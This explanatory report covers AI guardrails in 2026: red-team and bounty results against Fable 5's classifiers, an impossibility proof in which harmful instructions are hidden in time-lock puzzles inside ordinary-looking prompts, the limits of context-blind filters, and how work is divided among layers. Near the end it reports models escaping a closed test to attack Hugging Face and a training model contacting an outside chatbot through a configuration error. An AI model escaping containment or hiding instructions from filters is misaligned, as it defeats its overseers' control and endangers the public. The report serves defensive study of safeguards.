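No single jailbreak from the bounty programme got the cascade to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. A developer who had seen only the bounty results could have concluded that the system had no such weakness.

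Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system, which combined a probe with a classifier, and found no universal jailbreak at that level of detail. The system also had the lowest rate of serious weaknesses. The footnote is a reason for caution here too, because hours measure only how long people tried, not their skill or tools.

Getting past a guardrail can also make the assistant less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of the attacks that had worked against the old pair on a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. A test that records only whether harmful text appeared would miss this loss. The researchers warn that attackers could probably find methods that reduce accuracy less.

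### One model under two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but only Fable 5 has guardrails for cybersecurity. So Anthropic could directly compare a frontier model with and without them.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5, with its safeguards off, on flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser. The model produced a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%). Opus 4.8, the model that answered the requests Fable 5's guardrails blocked, had succeeded in 8.8% of attempts.

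Fable 5's guardrails nearly always detected this kind of work when nobody tried to hide it. In another test, on flaws in part of the Chrome browser, they flagged 407 of 410 runs, which is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 2%. The first flag came after 27 steps on average, so a guardrail for long tasks has to act before the accumulated steps become useful. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 made no progress on its cybersecurity evaluations when flagged requests were blocked instead of passed to Opus 4.8.

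The guardrails made no measurable difference to ordinary harmful requests. Anthropic tested both products without a system prompt on requests from 16 policy areas.

| | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Fable 5, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered harmlessly | 97.09% | 96.94% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.03% | 0.01% |

The differences are within the margins of error. Most of these requests concern subjects such as self-harm, drugs or fraud, which the new guardrails don't cover. The results therefore don't show that a guardrail for cyberattacks makes a model safer in general. The system prompt on claude.ai had a larger effect, raising Fable 5's harmless rate to 98.51%.

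### Attacking Fable 5 before its release

Anthropic tested Fable 5 against an adaptive automated attacker, a version of Opus 4.7 without safety training. The attacker could send up to 400 messages and return to an earlier point whenever the guardrail blocked it. It completed 73% of a set of short hacking tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, each with its usual safeguards, but only 5% with Fable 5.

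This comparison changes both the model and the guardrails, so it can't isolate the guardrails' effect. The right control would be Mythos 5 under the same attacker. It would probably complete most of the tasks, because Anthropic chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually do.

Anthropic said at the launch that 1,000 hours of outside testing had produced no universal jailbreak. But according to its system card, the participants in this public bounty attacked Opus 4.8 with guardrails similar to Fable 5's, not Fable 5 itself. They made about 100,000 attempts and succeeded on two of the simpler tasks. A smaller private competition on Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded.

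The rules made attacks harder than in practice. Participants couldn't reach the model through its programming interface, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't go back to an earlier point after a block. The automated attacker could go back, which may help explain why it still completed some tasks.

Specialist red-teamers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found weaknesses faster. They received the final guardrails before the launch and within a few hours had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get Fable 5 through several steps of a malicious task. They had not yet made it complete long tasks reliably, and were still testing when Anthropic released the model.

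The Institute warned against using these times to rank Fable 5 against other models, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks. The times also come from experts, and most criminals would need longer. Anthropic expected its guardrails to hold for several days of continuous attack by top experts.

Another outside partner got a very different result with published attacks. It sent Fable 5 harmful requests about cyberattacks, both on their own and with 30 public jailbreaks, and the model complied with none. A developer who ran only this test would have missed what the Institute found in a few hours.

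Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI systems, found one approach that let it use Opus 4.8, with guardrails like Fable 5's, to exploit a Firefox flaw. It had developed the approach against an earlier version of the guardrails and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. The approach didn't work on every task, so it wasn't a universal jailbreak, but it shows that changing a guardrail can delay attackers without stopping them.

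### The withdrawal and return

On 12 June, after the Amazon researchers' report on bypassing Fable 5's guardrails, the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to suspend both models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the government's use of export controls to restrict foreigners' access to advanced AI.

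Anthropic then compared Fable 5 with weaker models on the work described in the report. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same software vulnerabilities. Eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write code showing how to exploit one of them, as Fable 5 had done.

The Amazon researchers had shown that the guardrail could fail. Unlike a test with the guardrail on and off, this comparison examines whether that failure gave an attacker anything new. The weaker models' results suggest that it didn't. These results don't rule out more serious failures, and they come from the company whose product was under suspicion. Anthropic reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

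According to Anthropic, the bypass worked only on requests within a safety margin, which its classifiers block as a precaution even though they are probably harmless. A jailbreak can therefore defeat the classifier without giving access to the work it most needs to prevent. A single attack success rate would count this failure the same as one that did give access to that work.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. This figure measures the effect of one update on one known technique. It does not show how well the classifier handles a variation by someone who knows about the update. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine programming, but Anthropic gave no figure for this increase in its announcement.

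After the relaunch, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks, developed with partners. The scale rates jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks they work on, how much effort they need and how easily others could find them. The Amazon technique would score low on the first two criteria if Anthropic's tests are right. The scale could help governments distinguish a technique like this from a universal jailbreak, but people still have to agree on the scores.

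### When a guardrail starts blocking less

Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5 so that it could release the model weeks earlier than if it had first built a more precise classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains how the company cut these blocks by 85%, a reduction it announced on 7 August.

The model's weights stayed the same, so any difference in the responses users received came from the guardrail. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the rules, and retrained the classifier. Users could now ask Fable 5 to explain laboratory results or symptoms.

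However, the 85% figure measures only how much less often the guardrail intervened. A more accurate classifier could produce this drop, but so could a more permissive one. Suppose 20 of 1,000 blocked requests were dangerous. After an 85% cut, 150 blocks remain, which might include all 20 dangerous requests or only five. Anthropic checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research but published no rate of missed requests with the update.

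According to the system card for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September, the model's new cybersecurity guardrails flagged practically every example in a test of harmful requests. They also blocked some defensive programming sessions, far fewer than Fable 5's guardrails had but still more than those of Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model.

Part of this improvement came from a change in policy. Anthropic began allowing everyone to use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have. It continued to block the same work on compiled programs, which attackers more often have to use. Some requests that the classifier would have been correct to block under the old rules were therefore now permitted. A fair measure of the classifier's progress would apply the same rules to both versions.

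Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 against the automated attacker. Anthropic ran an updated version of this test on both models, having removed two tasks, added seven and improved how it checked the results. Using the same version for both was necessary because figures from different system cards don't always match. For example, Fable 5's harmless rate on claude.ai is 98.51% in the June card and 99.54% in the September card, a difference that Anthropic attributes to routine updates of its evaluations.

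Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that one involved only permitted work and six had produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got an exploit with the help of a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as much alone, but until someone tests this directly, it is unclear whether Fable 5.1 helped the testers in these four cases and, if so, whether its help was essential.

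Gray Swan, another testing company, used its own automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions, which could serve either attackers or defenders. It got useful answers to two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. Even if the harmful questions were a random sample, that result would still be consistent with a success rate of up to 3% for the same attacker on similar questions.

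## What guardrails miss, and how to divide the work

By late 2026, the best guardrails stopped nearly every attack in their developers' own tests. In most of those attacks, the attacker requested something recognizably dangerous, such as a weapon or a working exploit. Guardrails do worse when an attacker can hide the request from them, or when the harm isn't in the text they scan.

### When the model can decode more than the filter

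Every request has to pass through the guardrail, so developers usually build it from a smaller, faster model than the one it protects. It may then miss a request that only the larger model can decode. GPT-4 complied with more encoded requests than GPT-3.5 because it could read them, and a filter built on GPT-3.5 would have had the same trouble reading them. A developer could block all text that the filter can't read, but this doesn't help if the prompt looks ordinary.

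Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that no filter design removes this weakness for every possible model. Their main theorem concerns filters on prompts and makes four assumptions:

- The harmless prompts that the filter must let through vary a great deal.
- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- The filter's designers can send the model prompts and study its answers, but the filter has no full access to the model's weights in use.
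- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that take little time to make and a long time to solve, even with many computers.

Under these assumptions, there is a model that no such filter can protect. An attacker can write prompts that make the model produce harmful answers but that the filter can't distinguish from harmless prompts.

The best-known time-lock puzzle asks for this number:

$$b = a^{2^t} \bmod N, \qquad N = pq$$

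The notation means the remainder after dividing by $N$, and $p$ and $q$ are secret prime numbers. As far as anyone knows, a solver who doesn't know the primes has to square $a$ repeatedly, $t$ times in a row. The maker can take a shortcut by reducing the exponent $2^t$ modulo $(p-1)(q-1)$. For example, if $a = 2$, $t = 10$ and $N = 7 \times 11 = 77$, the maker reduces $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ modulo 60, which leaves 4, and calculates $2^4 = 16$. The solver gets the same 16 after ten squarings. A real puzzle uses primes with hundreds of digits and far more squarings.

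In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful instruction inside such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the wording of an ordinary prompt. Each choice between equally good words can carry a small part of the puzzle, which is why the theorem requires varied prompts. The model has enough time to recover the puzzle, solve it and follow the instruction, but the filter has to decide before it could solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the prompt from any other.

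The theorem shows that such a model exists, not that anyone's training has produced one. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may behave in a contrived way, but answer that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them. They cite the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. The comparison is a fair warning to a deployer that has to trust somebody else's model, but it is weak evidence about ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers have to work with the models that exist. Two other theorems rule out even much slower prompt filters, but only for a model that cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key.

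A filter on answers could still catch a harmful answer, since instructions for making a poison are recognizable however the user asked for them. Ball and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem about outputs. For every model, there is a second model of similar speed whose answers are harmful by some standard, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. Ball and colleagues choose the standard of harm as well as the second model, so the theorem doesn't cover harm that an expert can easily see. It fits subtler cases better, such as a business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering the company away from certain kinds of clients.

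Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. Their proofs support this if "safe" means a guarantee for every model. The proofs are consistent with the tests in which filters cut attack success from 86% to below 5%. Some newer guardrails also fall outside the proofs' assumptions. A probe reads the model's own computations, so it may detect a request that the model has already decoded. A developer could also use a filter as capable as the model, but Ball and colleagues ask who would then check the filter, and why anyone would still need the untrusted model. A cascade reduces the compute needed for a strong filter by sending it only a few percent of the traffic, but the first stage is again a weak filter.

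### Harm that depends on the situation

A guardrail can interpret text correctly and still lack the fact that makes an action dangerous. Choi and Kwon (2026) tested this in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* with AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. In one scenario, a program is writing heavily to a company's file server when an archiving job is scheduled. The cautious response is to log this and wait for a person. Then a monitor shows that the program has overwritten more than 4,000 files with scrambled data in 90 seconds and added ".locked" to their names. This looks like ransomware, and the agent should stop it immediately.

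The test had 24 such scenarios, covering security incidents, data, payments and physical devices. In each, new information made the cautious action harmful. Three guardrails received only the agent's proposed action, and a fourth also received a description of the current situation.

| Guardrail | Newly harmful actions caught | Openly destructive actions caught | Correct actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
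| Text patterns | 0 of 24 | 6 of 6 | 24 of 24 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0 of 24 | 3 of 6 | 24 of 24 |
| Model with a fixed policy | 0 of 24 | 6 of 6 | 18 of 24 |
| Model that also saw the situation | 24 of 24 | 6 of 6 | 24 of 24 |

The zeros are almost inevitable because "log and wait" is the same action before and after the monitor's report, so a guardrail that reads only the action has to classify it the same way both times. It could catch the harmful case only by blocking the harmless one too. The result shows a blind spot but not how often real agents run into it, as Choi and Kwon acknowledge. The perfect score in the last row is an upper bound, because the fourth guardrail received exactly the facts that mattered. A guardrail in a real company would have to find them among thousands of log entries, some of which an attacker might have written.

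More context can even make a guardrail worse. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked a simulated household robot that used GPT-4o to plan its actions. Without a guardrail, 47.7% of the attacks led to the intended harm, such as a fire. EMBGuard, a specialized classifier that checked the instruction before the robot made a plan, lowered this to 19.7%. When EMBGuard also received the image from the robot's camera, it missed 64% of the attacks instead of 33%, and the share that led to harm rose to 32.4%. The researchers suspect that the image diluted the warning signs in the text.

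Trained models can also fail to adapt when circumstances change. Choi and Kwon gave 12 models 351 written dilemmas, then added an update that made the safe choice harmful. When the models had first chosen correctly, they kept that choice after the update in 32.4% of cases on average, compared with 15.1% on ordinary common-sense questions. They often did so even though they could foresee the harm. When asked directly about the consequences, three models answered correctly in 84.7% of the cases where they had kept the harmful choice.

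Some of this persistence may be sensible distrust, since an assistant that believed every alarming claim would be easy to manipulate. In a smaller group of seven models, persistence rose from 25.0% to 44.4% when the researchers labelled the update as unverified. In the 24 agent scenarios, where the new information came from monitors and sensors, models from six families mostly chose the right action. The models' own judgement was a better safeguard there than a filter that read only their actions.

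A deployer can sometimes use an ordinary program to supply the missing context. The command "Refund £40 to this customer" is harmless if she has returned a £40 item, but it loses the supermarket money if she has already been refunded. The supermarket's order system can check this with certainty, so there is no reason to leave it to a classifier.

### What blocked work costs

Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, argue that any attempt to minimize the harm a guardrail lets through must cost something else. Either the answers become less useful, or the guardrail blocks more harmless ones or takes longer. They measure the loss of usefulness as

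$$\mathbb{E}\big[U(y) - U(y')\big]$$

where $y$ is the model's original answer, $y'$ is what remains after the guardrail, and $U$ scores how well each serves the user's purpose. All five researchers worked for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the guardrails they compared.

The argument holds when a developer is setting the threshold of a finished classifier, because a lower threshold flags more harmless content along with more harmful content, but it doesn't hold when the developer improves the design. For example, Anthropic's combination of a probe and a classifier used less compute than its older pair of classifiers, was harder to defeat and refused fewer harmless requests. Anthropic still has to choose a threshold for the new system, but the tradeoff is less severe.

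The robot study found a similar trade-off among six guardrails from different research groups. None was best at all three of stopping attacks, allowing safe work and responding quickly. Guardrails that applied fixed rules added almost no delay, while those that used a large language model were the slowest. A guardrail that checked each movement just before the robot made it could step in only after the robot had carried out part of the plan.

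False positives mostly harm people whose work resembles an attacker's. Anthropic's guardrails have blocked some defensive programming, and OpenAI warned that its own would sometimes interrupt cybersecurity defense. Longer tasks are more likely to be interrupted. If a guardrail wrongly stops 0.5% of the steps in a security review, and the errors are independent, a 200-step review has a 63% chance of being interrupted at least once.

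Developers can reduce this problem by giving vetted defenders looser guardrails, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. OpenAI offers stronger capabilities to approved specialists through its Daybreak programme for cyber defence and its Rosalind programme for the life sciences. This helps those who apply and pass, but a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project may have just as good a reason to look for flaws in it and less chance of getting through a company's vetting.

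### What a filter can't add

A filter can block a bad answer, but the model still has to write a good one. Suppose a customer tells the supermarket's assistant that she has mixed bleach and vinegar and her throat hurts. A filter that blocks the reply because it mentions toxic gas leaves her without help. A well-trained model tells her to get into fresh air and call the poison helpline. The guardrail could make the model retry after a poor answer, but the quality of the new answer would still depend on the model.

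The same is true of honesty. A content filter does not catch flattery or confident mistakes, which often begin with rewards that favour them, so the developer has to correct these faults in training. Refusals also need judgement. When a filter blocks a request, the user usually sees a standard notice, whereas a trained model can explain the problem, answer the harmless part of the question and suggest an alternative.

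### How far the protection multiplies

In the earlier example, safety training stopped 90% of attacks and a filter stopped 95%. If their failures are independent, 0.5% of attacks get past both. In the worst case, every attack that the filter misses also gets past the safety training, and 5% get through.

Overlap also affects which layer is worth improving. If the failures are independent, halving either layer's failure rate halves the combined failure rate. If they overlap completely, raising the model's score from 90% to 95% doesn't lower the combined rate, because the 5% that the filter misses still gets through. The developer would have to improve the filter or replace it with one that makes different mistakes.

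If a developer trains both layers on the same list of known jailbreaks, both will probably fail on the same prompts. The developer can reduce this overlap by building the filter on a different model, training it on different examples and having it check the answer as well as the request. But adaptive attackers search specifically for prompts that beat both layers.

Even the best case isn't reassuring if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

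$$1-(1-q)^n$$

| Attempts | 0.5% get through | 5% get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 40% |
| 50 | 22% | 92% |
| 500 | 92% | almost 100% |

An attacker with 500 attempts therefore does as well against independent layers as one with 50 attempts does against overlapping layers. Real attackers may need fewer attempts because they learn from each failure, but a dangerous project can require many correct answers.

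### Limiting the number of attempts

The developer can reduce $n$ by closing accounts, although it can't make $q$ zero. Suppose failures are independent and the filter checks every prompt, including those the model refuses. It flags 95% of the attempts, and the developer closes an account after the third flag. The attacker gets about three attempts per account, with a 1.6% chance of success before the account closes. The attacker would need about 160 accounts to reach the 92% in the table.

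This works only if new accounts are hard to get. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* states that a ban can extend to the user's other accounts and that the company tries to stop banned users from opening new ones. People review flagged activity because automated systems may not capture its intent, and users can appeal. This review is necessary even with a good filter. If each exchange on a harmless account has a 0.05% chance of a false flag, 1.4% of harmless accounts would have three or more flags after 1,000 exchanges.

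An attacker may also hide behind someone else's account. A company that resells access to a model can send thousands of people's requests to the developer under one name. From 20 November 2026, services that let others use OpenAI's models directly need OpenAI's approval, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). An app that only builds a model into its own features doesn't need approval on that basis alone, so the supermarket's assistant would probably be exempt. The supermarket should keep its own record of which customers repeatedly trigger the filter, because the developer may not be able to tell them apart. OpenAI also provides moderation tools to help deployers protect their users, according to its *Usage policies* (2026).

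### Dividing the work by type of harm

How strict a guardrail should be depends on how bad a miss would be compared with a false block. Let $p$ be the probability that an exchange is harmful, $H$ the cost of letting a harmful one through and $C$ the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking makes sense if

$$pH > (1-p)C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

If letting a rude reply through is twice as bad as a false block, the service should block when the probability that a reply is rude is above one third. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false block, a probability of one in a million is enough. Nobody can say exactly how bad each error is, but the formula shows why using a single threshold for all subjects is a mistake. In the earlier example, where 1.9% of the guardrail's flags were correct, blocking everything it flagged would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than about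 53 times as bad as a false block.

How to divide the work also depends on where the harm becomes visible. A recipe for a poison is visible in the text, a wrong refund in the order records, and flattery perhaps only when someone compares several answers. For a developer, this suggests the following division.

| Harm | Safety training | Guardrail | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, serious cyberattacks | Refuse dangerous details and answer harmless questions | Block at a low threshold, checking requests and answers together | Account investigations, access for vetted specialists |
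| Fraud, harassment | Refuse and offer a lawful alternative | Block clear cases and flag the rest for later review | Bans for repeated abuse |
| Self-harm, medical emergencies | Most of the work, since the user needs a good answer | Add a helpline and avoid blocking | Tests designed with clinicians |
| Flattery, false claims, poor advice | Nearly all of the work | Little use without a way to check facts | Tests for sycophancy, measures of true quality |
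| Harmful actions by an agent | Ask before doing anything irreversible | Monitor actions together with the situation | Narrow permissions, isolation from other systems |

The first row needs the most layers because one successful attack may cause a disaster. In the second, each successful attack usually does less damage and attackers repeat themselves, so the developer can collect evidence before acting. The third and fourth rows depend on training because a guardrail would either do harm by blocking or have nothing to detect.

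A deployer has fewer tools than the developer but knows its own business better. As long as it leaves the developer's filters on, it can rely on the developer for the first row and concentrate on harms the developer couldn't have anticipated.

| Harm | What the supermarket can do |
|---|---|
| Help with weapons or cyberattacks | Keep the developer's filters on and limit the assistant to shop subjects |
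| Wrong advice about products | Take safety information from checked product data and regularly test the assistant's answers |
| Abusive language | Set the developer's adjustable filter to a stricter level |
| Improper refunds, leaked addresses | Check customer records with ordinary software and have an employee approve large payments |
| Repeated attempts to misuse the assistant | Limit messages per customer and review those with several flags |

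The system prompt helps with most of these rows but shouldn't be the only protection in any of them, because models don't follow it reliably under pressure.

### OpenAI's division by stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the work among four layers: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it from other systems, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring for anything unusual. Which layer matters most depends on the stage of the model's life (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

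| Stage | Main protection |
|---|---|
| Research | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by employees | Safety training, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Safety training, classifiers and later investigation |

OpenAI doesn't yet trust training to prevent harm during research, when a model may not have finished its safety training and can take huge numbers of actions that nobody reads. Isolation has also failed. In July, models broke out of a supposedly closed cybersecurity test before attacking Hugging Face. On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours.

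The second incident is good evidence for having several layers, since monitoring caught what isolation had let through. It also shows that detection must be followed by a quick response. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, which makes the shutdown faster but doesn't shorten the time people take to decide on it. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that OpenAI delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because meeting its safety standards took longer than planned.

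For released models, OpenAI's approach largely matches the division by harm. It searches across accounts for cyberattacks, biological weapons, attempts to copy its models and misbehaviour by the models. It also bases the strength of its safeguards on what a model can do. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, so it placed the model in its "Critical" category, which triggered stronger requirements.

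Dividing the work by stage covers harm that a model causes during development, which the original case for guardrails left out. Dong and colleagues were concerned with users who attack a finished model. In both 2026 incidents, the model caused the trouble before any customer could use it, so a filter on customers' requests would not have helped.

### What the law expects

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter calls for developers of the most advanced models to assess severe risks, adopt safeguards that withstand attacks such as jailbreaks, and report on both. Its examples of safeguards include refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and gradual access for vetted users. Each developer chooses which safeguards to combine and justifies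 the choice.

OpenAI (2026) says its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices align with the EU code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The company also keeps its older Preparedness Framework, which can go beyond the law and, unlike the legal thresholds, doesn't depend on how much computing power was used to train a model. This matters for guardrails because a model's danger depends on its abilities and who can use it, as well as the size of its training run.

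Legal pressure can also come after a failure. EconoTimes reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from testing environments, and that the state asked for a court order requiring safeguards. The case concerns isolation and monitoring during development, not refusals or filters in a finished product.

These frontier rules mainly address the first and last rows of the developer's table. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI defines a systemic risk as one that could foreseeably kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. An assistant that tells a family to mix bleach and vinegar could put them all in hospital without coming near that threshold. Consumer and product safety law may still apply, but the supermarket and its supplier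 must decide for themselves which layer should prevent that answer.
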